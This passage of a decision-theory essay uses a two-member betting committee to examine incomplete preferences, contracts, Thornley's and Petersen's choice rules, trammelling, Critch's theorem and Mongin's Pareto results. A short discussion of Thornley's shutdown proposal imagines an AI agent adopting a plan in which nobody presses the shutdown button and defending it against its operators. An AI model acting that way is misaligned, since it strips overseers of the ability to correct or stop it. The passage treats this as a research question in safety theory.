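Signing helps only if the members keep the agreement, and Low would rather break it once the committee holds Bet A. A fine paid into the shared fund wouldn't discourage Low, since the committee would be paying itself. But the committee could deposit $8 with an outsider, who would keep the money if the committee took Bet A and then refused Bet B. Refusing Bet B would then leave Low with an expected $4.50, less than the $5 from both bets, so Low would accept Bet B. High could foresee this and approve Bet A.

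Some committees can't make agreements. In the dialogue, Wentworth remarks that the pancreas and the thalamus won't start trading energy with each other, even if the body would gain from it. Soares concedes that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps, and defends the claim only for intelligent agents. The probability functions that represent one undecided person can't negotiate either. Wentworth and Lorell say that a system can also precommit or modify itself, but the person as a whole must then see a reason to do so.

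The argument also assumes that the members care about what they end up with and not about the exchange itself. A family might have been equally happy to adopt either of two puppies, yet a year later refuse to swap their dog for the other one plus $50. Because they have become attached to their dog, they lose nothing by refusing, and a contract requiring the swap would have been a mistake. People don't usually become attached to bets in this way, and Low and High care only about the final total.

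Even members who all want a contract may disagree about its terms. Low could hold out for a coin toss between taking both bets and taking Bet A alone, which would be worth $8.75 to Low and nothing to High. High could hold out for a 60% chance of both bets and a 40% chance of Bet B alone, which would be worth $7 to High and nothing to Low. If neither gives way, the committee gets nothing. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that if bargaining breaks down, the members could end up with a worse arrangement than they might have had.

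Soares thinks members can avoid a breakdown if each knows what the others consider fair. One standard is that each member should get at least the midpoint between their best and worst possible deals. Here the midpoints are about $4.38 for Low and $3.50 for High, and taking both bets gives each of them more.

Low and High know each other's credences, which makes bargaining easier than when people hide what a deal is worth to them. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller both have private valuations, generally no procedure can guarantee every mutually beneficial trade without an outside subsidy.

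### Disagreement about future offers

Wentworth and Lorell point out that the pizza argument assumes David and John agree about which offers are likely. If they disagree, there may be no way to set the randomized contract's probabilities so that both find it attractive.

Low and High will sign a contract to take both Bets A and B despite disagreeing about the weather, because both know the bets are coming and the contract is worth $5 to each. But members who start from different priors may well also disagree about which bets a bookmaker will offer. Suppose he will offer only one bet, and that Low thinks there is a 20% chance it will be Bet A while High thinks there is an 80% chance. Both think his choice is independent of the weather. An agreement to take whichever bet comes is worth 0.2 × 12.50 − 0.8 × 7.50, or −$3.50, to Low, and 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5, or −$2, to High. Neither will sign, although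 both would if they agreed on any probability of Bet A between 37.5% and two-thirds.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might solve this, since members who disagree about what the bookmaker will offer can bet on it. Suppose High promises Low $10 if the bookmaker offers Bet B, and Low promises High $10 if he offers Bet A. Each expects to gain $6 from these promises. If each values a dollar in its own account as much as a dollar in the shared fund, the agreement and the promises together are worth $2.50 to Low and $4 to High, so both will sign.

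This works only for members with money of their own, and Low and High have only the shared fund. An outside insurer couldn't easily substitute for private accounts. Low would want a policy at even odds that paid the fund if Bet B came and charged it if Bet A came, but High would veto it.

Low and High could trade influence instead. They might agree that High will decide the committee's next bet alone if the bookmaker offers Bet A, and that Low will decide it if he offers Bet B. Each expects to be the one who decides. That makes up for the bad bet each expects today only if the next decision is worth enough, so the contract may work for a committee with a long future but fail for one that is about to dissolve.

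### Thornley's objections

The philosopher Elliott Thornley accepts that the veto rule can lead agents to pass up gains but denies that they must complete their preferences to avoid this. In his view, Wentworth and Lorell consider only a short-sighted version of the rule, in which the agent compares each offer with its current position and ignores later offers.

A far-sighted agent could follow a rule that Thornley adapts from Weatherson's Caprice. The agent rejects a series of trades if another available series is at least as good by every member's ranking and better by at least one, and it picks arbitrarily among the rest. If this agent knows that it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it won't stay with mushroom. But if anchovy is the only offer, it may accept or refuse, so its preferences are still incomplete. For Bets A and B, the only choice the rule forbids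 is refusing both. Unlike the strict version of Weatherson's rule, it permits taking both, because no other plan is better for both members.

Thornley argues that a short-sighted agent also has no reason to change. It doesn't know that it could have had pepperoni, so its loss is like failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

Wentworth replied that an agent that plans ahead may still not know which offers will come. When someone offers David and John anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Thornley answered that a far-sighted agent can include such chances in its plans and apply the same rule. For example, if there is an 80% chance that Bet B will follow Bet A, taking every bet is worth $6.50 to Low and $3 to High, so the rule forbids refusing every bet.

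The contracts can still do better than arbitrary picking. If the committee chose with equal probability among Bet A alone, Bet B alone and both bets, each member would value the result at about $3.33, and both would rather sign a contract for the certain $5. If Bet B has only a 40% chance of following, no single plan is better for both members than refusing everything, but the coin toss between two plans is better for both. A defender of Thornley's rule could avoid these losses by applying it to randomized plans too.

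His division between far-sighted and short-sighted agents also leaves out Low and High. They foresee both offers, yet their vetoes still lead them to refuse both. To follow Thornley's rule, they would have to give up vetoes, just as they would under Wentworth and Lorell's contract. They therefore have a reason to sign something. But an agreement never to follow a dominated plan would be enough to secure the $5, and it wouldn't require them to rank every possible bet in advance. (One reply is that following such a rule would gradually complete their preferences anyway.)

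### When a designer chooses the preferences

David and John look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which Wentworth and Lorell admit is an odd combination. They suggest that it makes more sense if the foresight comes from outside the agent. A designer might choose a short-sighted agent's preferences before it starts trading, or evolution or AI training might shape them. The agent would then have complete preferences without ever having noticed a loss.

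Thornley responds that completing the preferences helps the designer only if some offers are likelier than others. His example works for the committee too. Suppose the committee is short-sighted and will face one of two situations, each with probability 0.5:

- It has no bets and can accept Bet A. Only if it accepts will the bookmaker later offer to replace Bet A with $5.
- It has Bet A and can give it up. Only if it does will the bookmaker later offer to return Bet A with a $5 bonus.

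Let *p* be the probability that the committee chooses no bets over Bet A. In the first situation, choosing no bets leaves it with nothing when it could have had $5. In the second, choosing Bet A leaves it without the bonus. The probability that it ends up with less than it could have had is

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5.

The designer can make the committee always choose Bet A or never choose it, but the probability stays at 0.5 either way. If the first situation has probability 0.6, always choosing Bet A lowers the figure to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer has to make the committee far-sighted, and a far-sighted committee can avoid dominated plans without complete preferences.

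This limits the designer argument but doesn't refute it. Real offers are rarely so evenly balanced, and a designer who knew that Elga's bookmaker was coming could make the committee accept Bet A and then Bet B. Thornley grants that training might complete an agent's preferences even if its designers would rather leave them incomplete. He also concedes that the agent might not resist the change, since gaining a preference between two options it couldn't compare doesn't have to make it choose anything it currently likes less. Whether training completes preferences matters for his proposal to make AI agents accept being shut down, which relies on agents that don't rank an early shutdown against a late one and so won't give anything up to bring about either.

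## Whether a committee that avoids dominated plans acts on one prior

Thornley asks less of a committee than Wentworth and Lorell do. He thinks it must avoid dominated plans but need not rank every pair of options or settle on one opinion about the weather. A theorem brings the two positions closer. If the members want the same thing and can choose whole plans in advance, including plans that depend on a coin toss, then every undominated plan is best according to some weighted average of their priors, which is called a supporting prior for the plan.

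### The theorem and its proof

A plan is undominated if no other available plan has a higher expected payoff for every member, where member *i* calculates expected payoffs using their own prior *p*ᵢ. According to the theorem, a plan is undominated if and only if it has the highest expected payoff under some mixture Σ*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ of the members' priors, where the weights *w*ᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1.

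The easy direction is that a plan that is best under some mixture of the members' priors can't be dominated. If another plan were better for every member, it would also be better under that mixture.

For the other direction, each plan can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the members' expected payoffs. Randomizing between two plans can produce any point on the line between them, so the available points form a convex set. The points that every member ranks above *π* also form a convex set, and if *π* is undominated, no available plan lies in it. As in Samet's proof about common priors, a flat surface separates the two sets. It passes through *π*, and its equation gives each member a weight. No weight can be negative, because the set above *π* extends upward without limit for every member. So no available plan has a higher weighted total than *π*.

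Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, uses this geometry to prove a more general result about players who may also have different goals. When the goal is shared, one more step turns the weights into a prior. If *u*(*π*, *s*) is the payoff of the plan in state *s*, then

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*V*ᵢ(*π*) = Σₛ [Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*s*)] *u*(*π*, *s*).

The expression in brackets is a probability function, so the weighted total is the expected payoff for a single agent with that function as its prior.

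For Low and High, let *w* be Low's weight. The mixture's credence in H is then 0.8 − 0.7*w*, and the four plans for Bets A and B have these values in dollars:

| Plan | Value under the mixture | Best when Low's weight is |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bet | 0 | never |
| Bet A alone | 17.5*w* − 5 | 4/7 or more |
| Bet B alone | 10 − 17.5*w* | 2/7 or less |
| Both bets | 5 | between 2/7 and 4/7 |

The mixture's credence is 60% at a weight of 2/7 and 40% at a weight of 4/7. Taking both bets is not best under either member's prior, so the prior that supports a plan can be one that no member holds. Refusing both bets is never best, because taking both is always worth $5 more.

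### Why the committee needs whole plans and coin tosses

The theorem doesn't apply to a committee that votes on bets one at a time. The veto committee refuses Bets A and B, and no mixture of its members' priors would justify refusing both.

Ambiguity-averse people can make a similar mistake. In Ellsberg's problem with two draws from the same urn, suppose betting on blue in the first draw earns a one-cent bonus. Someone who applies the maximin rule to each draw separately will still bet on red and then on not red. Together these bets are worth 1/3 + 2/3, or $1, whatever the number of blue marbles. Betting on blue and then on not blue is always worth $1.01, because the uncertain parts cancel. An agent who compared whole plans would see that the first plan is dominated.

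Whether the committee can randomize also matters. When Bet B has only a 40% chance of following Bet A, as in the earlier case, no plan without a coin toss is better for both members than refusing everything. Yet no prior supports refusing everything, because taking every bet is better when Low's weight is above 2/21, and refusing Bet A but taking Bet B if it comes is better when Low's weight is below 4/7. Once the committee can toss a coin between those two plans, refusing everything is dominated.

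*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) describes the same effect in terms of decision rules. Maximality usually permits more options than Levi's E-admissibility, but if the agent can randomize, the two rules permit the same ones. (For a committee, the set of functions has to include the mixtures as well as the members' own priors.)

### How the weights respond to evidence

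Critch's paper concerns two parties, such as countries or companies, who might build an AI system to act for both. In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at zero. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this to an even split.

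A robot that kept fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's expected utilities couldn't follow this plan. It would give Bob everything if Alice's weight were below 1/3, split the cake if her weight were between 1/3 and 2/3, and give her everything if it were above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it would be indifferent between two of these options. Under any fixed weights, at least one of Alice and Bob expects no more than 20.

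Critch proves that an undominated plan must instead multiply each player's starting weight by the probability that player gave to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, and she gets the cake. Critch interprets serving the better predictor's goals in this way as settling a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) presents the result as an extension of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group maximizes a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities. Fixed weights work when the members have the same beliefs, because they all give the same probability to every observation and the weights never change.

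Low and High have the same goal, so a shift in their weights changes only whose probabilities count for more. The weights follow Bayes' rule, as did the wealth shares of members who bet with each other. If they start with equal weights, the forecast of rain that both consider 80% reliable lowers Low's weight to about 28%, because Low had given that forecast a 26% probability and High had given it 68%. The committee's credence in rain then matches the 76.6% that a single agent would reach by updating the average prior.

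An observer can easily mistake such a shift for a change of mind. Suppose Low's starting weight is 1/4, so that the committee's credence in rain tomorrow is 62.5% and it takes Bet B alone. If tomorrow is dry, Low's weight rises to 60%, because Low gave dry weather a probability of 90% and High gave it only 20%. If Low and High still give rain on the following day probabilities of 10% and 80%, the committee's credence for that day is 38%, and it takes Bet A alone when the bookmaker returns. The same prior supports the committee's opposite choices on the two days.

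### Different problems, different priors

Opposite choices need different supporting priors if the committee gets no news between them. Suppose the committee takes only Bet B, and the bookmaker then unexpectedly offers the same two bets on the same day's weather again. This time the committee takes only Bet A. Each choice is undominated in its own problem, but taking only Bet B requires a credence of at least 60%, and taking only Bet A requires one of at most 40%.

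If the committee had known about all four offers, the theorem would have applied to them together. The committee's combined plan, taking one bet from each pair, guarantees $5, whereas taking all four bets guarantees $10. The combined plan is therefore dominated, and no single prior supports it. A committee that avoids dominated plans has to act on one prior only across the choices it plans for together.

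A committee can also choose an undominated plan without using a prior that supports it. A committee that applies the maximin rule to whole plans will take both Bets A and B. So will a committee that looks through the four plans and picks this one because it guarantees $5. Any credence between 40% and 60% supports their choice, but neither committee had to form one. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that avoiding dominated strategies offers very little guidance about what to believe or do. It gives no reason to prefer maximizing expected utility under a precise prior to alternatives such as the maximin rule or minimizing regret. Someone who thinks agents ought to start from a prior has to defend that on other grounds, such as simplicity.

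This is right about the procedure, but the theorem still applies to the resulting plan. However a committee picks its plan, if the plan is undominated, someone with the right prior could have picked it too.

### Petersen's rule

Thornley's proposal raises the question of how a committee can keep to an undominated plan as it goes along. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proposes a rule for this called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on a rule for single choices from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, an agent first eliminates every option that it ranks below another, and then any option that it considers exactly as good as one it has eliminated.

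Petersen's rule applies this test to the plans still open to the agent. It then excludes any plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. Suppose the committee starts with Bets A and B and can cancel B and then A. After it cancels B, its members disagree about whether A is better than nothing. But at the start, ending with nothing was worse than keeping both bets, so the rule requires the committee to keep A.

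Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The agent's preferences need not be complete, or even transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. Petersen proves that the rule makes such agents invulnerable under three accounts of choice over time:

- **Naive choice.** The agent picks a plan afresh at every step. The proof covers uncertain events as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do after them.
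- **Backward induction.** Bradley's rule alone isn't enough here, but Petersen's is, and the proof no longer needs the restriction on probabilities.
- **Resolute choice.** No separate proof is needed, because the agent never carries out a plan that was worse than another from the start.

These theorems refute the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to dominated plans, but they don't show that an agent has a reason to follow the rule. Gustafsson's objection to such proposals, much like Elga's in Sally's case, is that an option the agent has already given up has no bearing on its present choice. Petersen's rule is easier to defend than resolute choice in general, because it uses the earlier comparison only to decide between plans that the agent's current preferences leave open. But someone who thinks that only the future matters will still reject it.

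### From different values to different priors

For simplicity, Petersen assumes that the agent has precise beliefs and incomplete values. In committee terms, the members agree about the probability of rain but disagree about what they want. Low and High want the same things but disagree about the probability, so the proofs don't cover them directly.

The main step still works if every member updates by conditionalization and gives each possible piece of news a positive probability. Suppose the members adopt an undominated plan and then hear a forecast. If they all now preferred another way of continuing, they could have written it into the original plan. Each member's expected gain from that change would have been the probability they gave the forecast multiplied by their gain after hearing it, which is positive for everyone. The original plan would then have been dominated. So the members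 never all want to change an undominated plan after hearing news, even if they disagreed about how likely that news was.

A committee that plans this way also has no reason to pay to avoid information. In the covered-coin example, the veto committee would pay the forecaster to stay silent. With a binding plan, Low and High can instead agree to place the bet on the coin whatever the forecaster announces. Each then expects $2.50, the same as if the forecaster had said nothing.

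In the discussion under the post, Petersen explains that an agent with several permissible options doesn't mind which one it gets, or whether it gets a lottery over them instead. This doesn't carry over to Low and High. Taking Bet A alone and taking Bet B alone are both undominated, but an even chance of one or the other is worth $2.50 to each member, and both would rather have the certain $5. No weight for Low makes both single bets best at once, so by the theorem any lottery that gives each a positive chance is dominated.

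### Trammelling

Even if Petersen's rule keeps an agent with incomplete preferences from losing money, each choice might restrict later ones until the agent acts just like one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

In an argument written with Eric Chen, Petersen replies by distinguishing what an agent may do, must do and actually does. A mule that can't compare hay with water might pick hay at random and start walking toward it. Anyone watching can now predict where the mule will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it was free to choose either. Similarly, an agent that knows its options, or has beliefs about them, picks among plans that were all permissible at the start, and carrying one out doesn't change the fact that it was free to choose another.

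This reply doesn't work for offers the agent never considered, and Petersen accepts that trammelling can happen in those cases. Suppose the committee holds both bets and expects only an offer to cancel Bet B. It cancels Bet B, and the bookmaker then surprises it by offering to cancel Bet A. If this were the only choice the committee had faced, it could keep or cancel Bet A. But an extended version of the rule makes it keep Bet A, because cancelling would leave it with no bets when it could have kept both, which is better than having none.

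Petersen proves limits on this effect for decisions that involve no chance events. If a surprise brings new choices but no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs. If it brings new outcomes, the agent remains free to choose among any that it can't compare, as long as none of them is worse than something it could already have had. Petersen also shows that if the outcomes fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes, it always stays free to choose among at least the best outcomes of each class, however many choices it faces.

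That guarantee suits an agent whose outcomes differ in some way that nothing else can make up for. It doesn't suit Low and High, because money can make up for the differences between their options. As a committee, they can't rank Bet A against no bets, but both prefer Bet A plus $6 to either one, since it is worth $18.50 to Low and $1 to High, so their outcomes don't fall into separate classes. The committee keeps its freedom to choose only where nothing it passed up was better for both members, and a generous enough offer can remove that freedom.

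### Completing preferences early or late

Critics of Thornley's version of Caprice object that it completes an agent's preferences one decision at a time. When the committee refuses Bet A, it has to take Bet B, and from then on it acts as if Low's weight were at most 2/7. Further decisions within the same plan narrow the range of weights consistent with its choices, as they do under the narrowing rule.

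A defender can answer with a series of trades that fits no single credence. The committee accepts Bet A, later gives it up for nothing, and then turns down Bet A with a $1 bonus. With no news about the weather, accepting the bet requires a credence in H of at most 60%, and turning it down with the bonus requires a credence of at least 64%. Thornley's rule allows the whole series, because the committee ends with no bets and High values Bet A with the bonus at −$4.

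But if the committee foresaw all three offers, the series is only a roundabout way of ending up with nothing, which is what an agent with a credence of 70% would want. The extra trades cost nothing, so the final result still fits one prior. The trades are evidence of incomplete preferences only if the committee made each decision without knowing what would come next.

Wentworth made a related objection to Petersen's rule in the discussion under the post. As he understood it, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In his view, all the trammelling still happens, just at the first step. Nobody could have predicted which complete preferences the agent would adopt, but that doesn't mean it adopted none.

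Petersen replied that an agent's choice doesn't reveal a preference that would predict its next choice. For example, the person who can't compare a safari with a scuba holiday still can't if one of them comes with $50. Offered a safari, a safari with $50 or a scuba holiday, they will reject the plain safari and might take either of the others. We could explain this with complete preferences by describing them as indifferent between those two, but that would wrongly predict that they would always choose a scuba holiday with $50 over a safari with $50.

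Wentworth was interested in Thornley's plan for AI agents that accept being shut down. If such an agent chose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then defended that plan against its operators, knowing that another plan had also been permissible would be little comfort. Petersen agreed that permissibility alone doesn't make an agent safe to shut down, and said that this safety has to come from Thornley's other requirements.

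### Which disagreements are about behavior

Whether choosing a plan at the first step counts as trammelling depends only on how the term is defined. Petersen uses it for a shrinking set of permissible options, which does not occur when the agent foresees its choices. Wentworth uses it for behavior that fits complete preferences, which occurs immediately. Both would predict the same actions from an agent that has chosen its plan. Similarly, whether a committee that takes both bets because $5 is certain "acts on" a credence of 50% depends only on what "acts on" means.

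The disagreement about the next problem is real. Suppose a hundred committees just like Low and High's are each offered Elga's bets and decide separately. If they must all act on the same prior, they will all make the same choice, unless options tie. If each may choose any undominated plan, some may take Bet A alone, some Bet B alone and some both. No single prior could explain all these choices, although some prior could explain each one.

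The members also have a reason to give up this freedom, since both would rather have the certain $5 than let the committee pick at random among the three plans. A defender of incomplete preferences could say that the members, like Mahtani's wavering people, have no credences about how the committee will pick. This is plausible for a hesitant person, but less so for a committee that settles disputes by drawing lots.

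Whether a committee acts on one prior therefore depends largely on how many of its future choices it can foresee and whether it can bind itself to a single plan for all those choices. If it could do this for its whole future, including its own coin tosses, a single prior would support everything it did. Real committees receive offers they did not foresee, and they may act on a different prior each time.

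## Whether internal bets make the committee better off, and what competition rewards

When Low and High each put $50 into a separate account and bet with each other on H, each expects to end up with about $74.75. But the two accounts will hold a total of $100 whatever the weather, so at least one member is wrong about the chance of rain. Some economists therefore doubt that such a bet is an improvement, even though both members want it.

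Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, retell the story of a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz thought there was a 90% chance that it did, and Wilson thought there was a 10% chance. The loser would pay the winner $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100, or $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

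People often trade because they want different things, and few economists object to that. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two mathematically identical trades. In the first, Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple because she prefers apples and he prefers bananas. In the second, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a 1/3 chance, and they bet a dollar on it. An onlooker has no reason to talk Alice out of her trade, because nobody can be mistaken about liking apples, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about the chance that oil will cost that much.

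### Agreeing for opposite reasons

According to the Pareto principle, if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group should too. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that this agreement carries no weight when people reach it for conflicting reasons. He calls this "spurious unanimity".

In Mongin's example, an international organization offers to build a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a rich, fast-growing neighbor. Some of the poor country's people expect the neighbor's goods and techniques to replace their old way of life, and they look forward to it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

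Low and High could agree in the same way if they had different goals. Suppose High cares only about the opera house and Low only about the football club. A donor will give $100 to the opera if it rains and to the club if it doesn't. Both members prefer this to the reverse arrangement, because High thinks the opera has an 80% chance of getting the money and Low thinks the club has a 90% chance. No shared credence in rain could make them both prefer it, since it would have to be above 50% for High and below 50% for Low.

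### Mongin's impossibility result

In 1995, Mongin proved that a group can't respect every unanimous preference if its members differ enough in both beliefs and tastes. The theorem assumes that each member maximizes expected utility and that the group must too, with its own probability and utility functions. If the group must follow its members only when all of them strictly prefer an option, it has to adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If it must also respect cases where some members are indifferent, no probabilities and utilities will work.

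Two offers to the opera lover and the football fan show why. The first would give the opera $1 if it rains and take $3 from it otherwise. High expects a gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 20 cents, and Low doesn't care, so the group should accept. It will do so only if its credence in rain is above 75%. The second offer would give the club $1 if it stays dry and take $3 from it if it rains. Low expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3, or 60 cents, and High doesn't care, so the group should accept this too, but it will do so only if its credence in rain is below 25%.

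Mongin reports that most writers on the theorem would give up the Pareto principle and keep the requirement that the group maximize expected utility. He thinks spurious unanimity is a more direct reason to give up the principle, because that argument doesn't depend on how a group ought to reason.

### Why a shared fund avoids the problem

The two offers conflict because each affects money that only one member cares about. Separate accounts have the same effect, since a dollar in High's account matters only to High. The accounts that make internal bets possible therefore also create Mongin's problem.

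Members who share a fund all care about the same dollars. If Low and High both expect an option to earn the fund more, then anyone whose credence is an average of theirs expects the same. A linear pool therefore respects all their unanimous preferences. Neither member's agreement can depend on the other being wrong, because both would favor the option even if they shared Low's credence.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study members who are undecided. In their example, two politicians considering a reform, Ann and Bob, both give a certain international development a probability somewhere between 20% and 80%. If it happens, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob. If it doesn't, the reform is worth −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob. Neither politician will judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, because Ann expects a gain of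 10 if the probability is 80%, and Bob does if it is 20%. But the reform's values to them add up to −40 whether or not the development happens. Their shared reservation of judgment is spurious, even though they have the same set of priors.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that if a group always copies its members' shared reservations, it usually has to ignore the tastes of all but one member. To avoid this, they apply the requirement only where the members' tastes agree. Then, for every way of picking one prior from each member, the group's set of priors must contain some mixture of those picked. Danan and colleagues (2016) had already proved that if the group respects unanimous preferences where tastes agree, its set can contain only such mixtures.

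Low and High each have one prior and share a goal, so these conditions require only that the group's credences lie between 10% and 80%. Both a single credence of 45% and the whole range meet them. Respect for unanimity therefore doesn't settle whether the committee should have a precise credence.

Even people with a shared goal can agree on a mistake if they have seen different evidence. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, describe two people who give three possible states of the world probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One privately learns that the third state is false, and the other learns that the first is. Each now gives the middle state a probability of about 4%, so both would bet heavily against it. But their combined evidence rules out the other two states, so the middle state must be true. Mongin gives a similar example in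 which people reverse their verdicts after hearing each other's. Low and High have no private evidence to share, because they differ only in their starting probabilities.

### Two tests for a trade

Gilboa and colleagues propose that a trade should count as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it by their own beliefs and there is some single belief by which they would all prefer it. Nobody has to hold that single belief.

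The test allows people who disagree to share risks. Suppose Agnes gives her start-up a 90% chance of earning $10 million but won't risk her own $1 million on it. Barry, an investor, gives it only a 30% chance but will put up the money in return for half the profit. Any chance of success above one in six would justify the deal to both.

But bets between people whose wealth was certain beforehand always fail the test. A risk-neutral or risk-averse person will give up certain wealth only for higher expected wealth. A bet only moves money between the bettors, so their expected wealth can't all be higher under any single belief.

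A bookmaker can also exploit people who make trades that fail the test. Gilboa and colleagues prove that after seeing such a trade, he can design a bet that at least some of the traders will accept whenever their wealth is certain. He can then charge them a fee and make a sure profit without knowing their exact credences.

*Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (2026) points out that a seller can exploit disagreement on any scale. For example, a seller could charge Low and High $50 each for an arrangement under which Low pays High $100 if it rains and High pays Low $100 if it doesn't. Low expects to come out $30 ahead and High $10 ahead, but the seller keeps the $100 in fees and delivers nothing. If the members don't mind risk and can afford the stakes, multiplying every sum by ten brings in $1,000. The paper uses a version of the common-belief test to exclude such revenue when judging how much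 a seller could earn.

Brunnermeier and colleagues designed their test for a planner who knows that some people's beliefs are distorted but doesn't know whose. The planner evaluates each outcome using every person's belief and every weighted average of those beliefs. An outcome is "belief-neutral superior" to another if it gives higher total welfare under all of them. Leaving the pillow alone is superior to the bet, because under any of these beliefs the $100 only changes hands and the $50 is lost.

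A second version of the test doesn't require the planner to add up people's welfare. For example, under Stiglitz's belief, both men would do better if Wilson handed Stiglitz $80 and they kept the pillow, and under Wilson's belief, both would do better if Stiglitz handed over the $80 instead.

The belief-neutral test is sometimes inconclusive. Suppose removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to the public, and Wilson had been 90% sure that the pillow was poisonous. The bet would then be worthwhile given Wilson's belief but wasteful given Stiglitz's.

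The two tests also treat the original bet differently. By the common-belief test, the bet is no improvement on leaving the pillow alone, but because both men want to bet, leaving it alone is no improvement either. By the belief-neutral test, the bet is worse, even though both men want it. Overriding their wishes is easier to defend if their disagreement comes from overconfidence than if they reasonably started from different priors, a case that Brunnermeier and colleagues set aside.

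### Testing the committee's deals

An internal bet between Low and High fails the common-belief test. If both had a credence of 45%, neither would expect to gain from trading a ticket at 45 cents. At any other shared credence, one would expect to gain from that trade and the other to lose.

The belief-neutral verdict depends on the members' attitudes to risk. If they are risk-neutral and the bet costs nothing to arrange, total welfare is the same with or without it. If they have logarithmic utility, their total utility increases with the product of their account balances. The bet in which each starts with $50 lowers that product from 2,500 to about 988 if it rains and about 1,488 if it doesn't, so it reduces total welfare whatever one believes about the weather.

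The bet might still help the committee indirectly, by giving the member who forecast better more weight in later decisions. But as in Acme's case, a secretary could adjust the weights without moving any money.

The contract to take both of Elga's bets passes both tests easily, since it earns $5 whatever the weather. So does the agreement to take whichever single bet a coin toss selects. By any credence *p* in H, that agreement is worth

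½(15 − 25*p*) + ½(25*p* − 10) = $2.50.

The tests give different results for a contract that combines a real agreement with a bet. In the earlier case, Low and High disagreed about which single bet the bookmaker would offer, and an agreement to take whichever bet was offered was worth −$3.50 to Low and −$2 to High. They signed only because High also promised Low $10 if the offer was Bet B, which High thought unlikely, and Low promised High $10 if it was Bet A, which Low thought unlikely.

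This agreement loses money under every average of the members' beliefs, and the promises only move money between them, so the contract fails the belief-neutral test. But it passes the common-belief test, because if both members believed that a fair coin would decide the offer, the promises would cancel out on average and the agreement would be worth $2.50 to each. Neither member believes this, and no average of their beliefs implies it, because Bet A is more likely under all of them on rainy days, when it loses.

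Gilboa and colleagues deliberately allow common beliefs of this kind. They argue that if people disagree, some of them must be wrong, so perhaps all of them are. That is a good reason to permit the contract, but it only weakly supports recommending it to a committee whose members both expect the underlying agreement to lose money.

### Average earnings

Competition could reward some ways of betting over others even if no member ever signs a contract. Suppose a bookmaker offers a pair of bets every day, it rains on a fraction *q* of days, and nobody learns from the weather. The average daily earnings are as follows, in dollars:

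| Bettor | Offered A and B | Offered A\* and B\* |
|---|---|---|
| Committee under the any-member rule | +5 | −5 |
| Committee under the veto rule | 0 | 0 |
| Committee with a contract to take A and B | +5 | 0 |
| High alone (80%) | 25*q* − 10 | 25*q* − 15 |
| Low alone (10%) | 15 − 25*q* | 10 − 25*q* |
| Single bettor at 50% | +5 | 0 |

High's precise credence does not guarantee success. When the bookmaker offers A and B, High takes only B. High then does worse than the veto committee if it rains on fewer than 40% of days, and does better than the committee with the contract only if it rains on more than 60% of days. High earns $10 a day if it rains on 80% of days and loses $7.50 a day if it rains on 10%.

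The committee with the contract earns as much as the single bettor at 50%, although its members still disagree. Sure losses, missed gains and inaccurate credences therefore reduce earnings from these bets, but imprecision itself does not. Imprecision can still be expensive when the bookmaker offers only one bet. If he offers only Bet B and it rains on 80% of days, the veto committee passes up an average of $10 a day.

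Kyburg and Teng (2013), in *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability*, simulated a similar contest. Two players bet on tosses of a coin with an unknown bias by buying or selling, at a random price, a ticket that paid $1 on heads. The sharp player began by treating every bias as equally likely, updated after each toss, and always had an exact estimate of the probability of heads. The cautious player kept a range of estimates that began at 0 to 1 and narrowed as evidence came in. Like a veto committee, the cautious player bought only when the price was below the range and sold only when it was above.

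Kyburg and Teng also limited the number of bets each player could make. In games of 20 tosses, with a 90% confidence level for the range, the players earned these average profits per permitted bet, in cents:

| Bets permitted | Sharp player | Cautious player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 53 |
| 6 | 33 | 48 |
| 10 | 32 | 39 |
| 14 | 31 | 30 |
| 20 | 30 | 21 |

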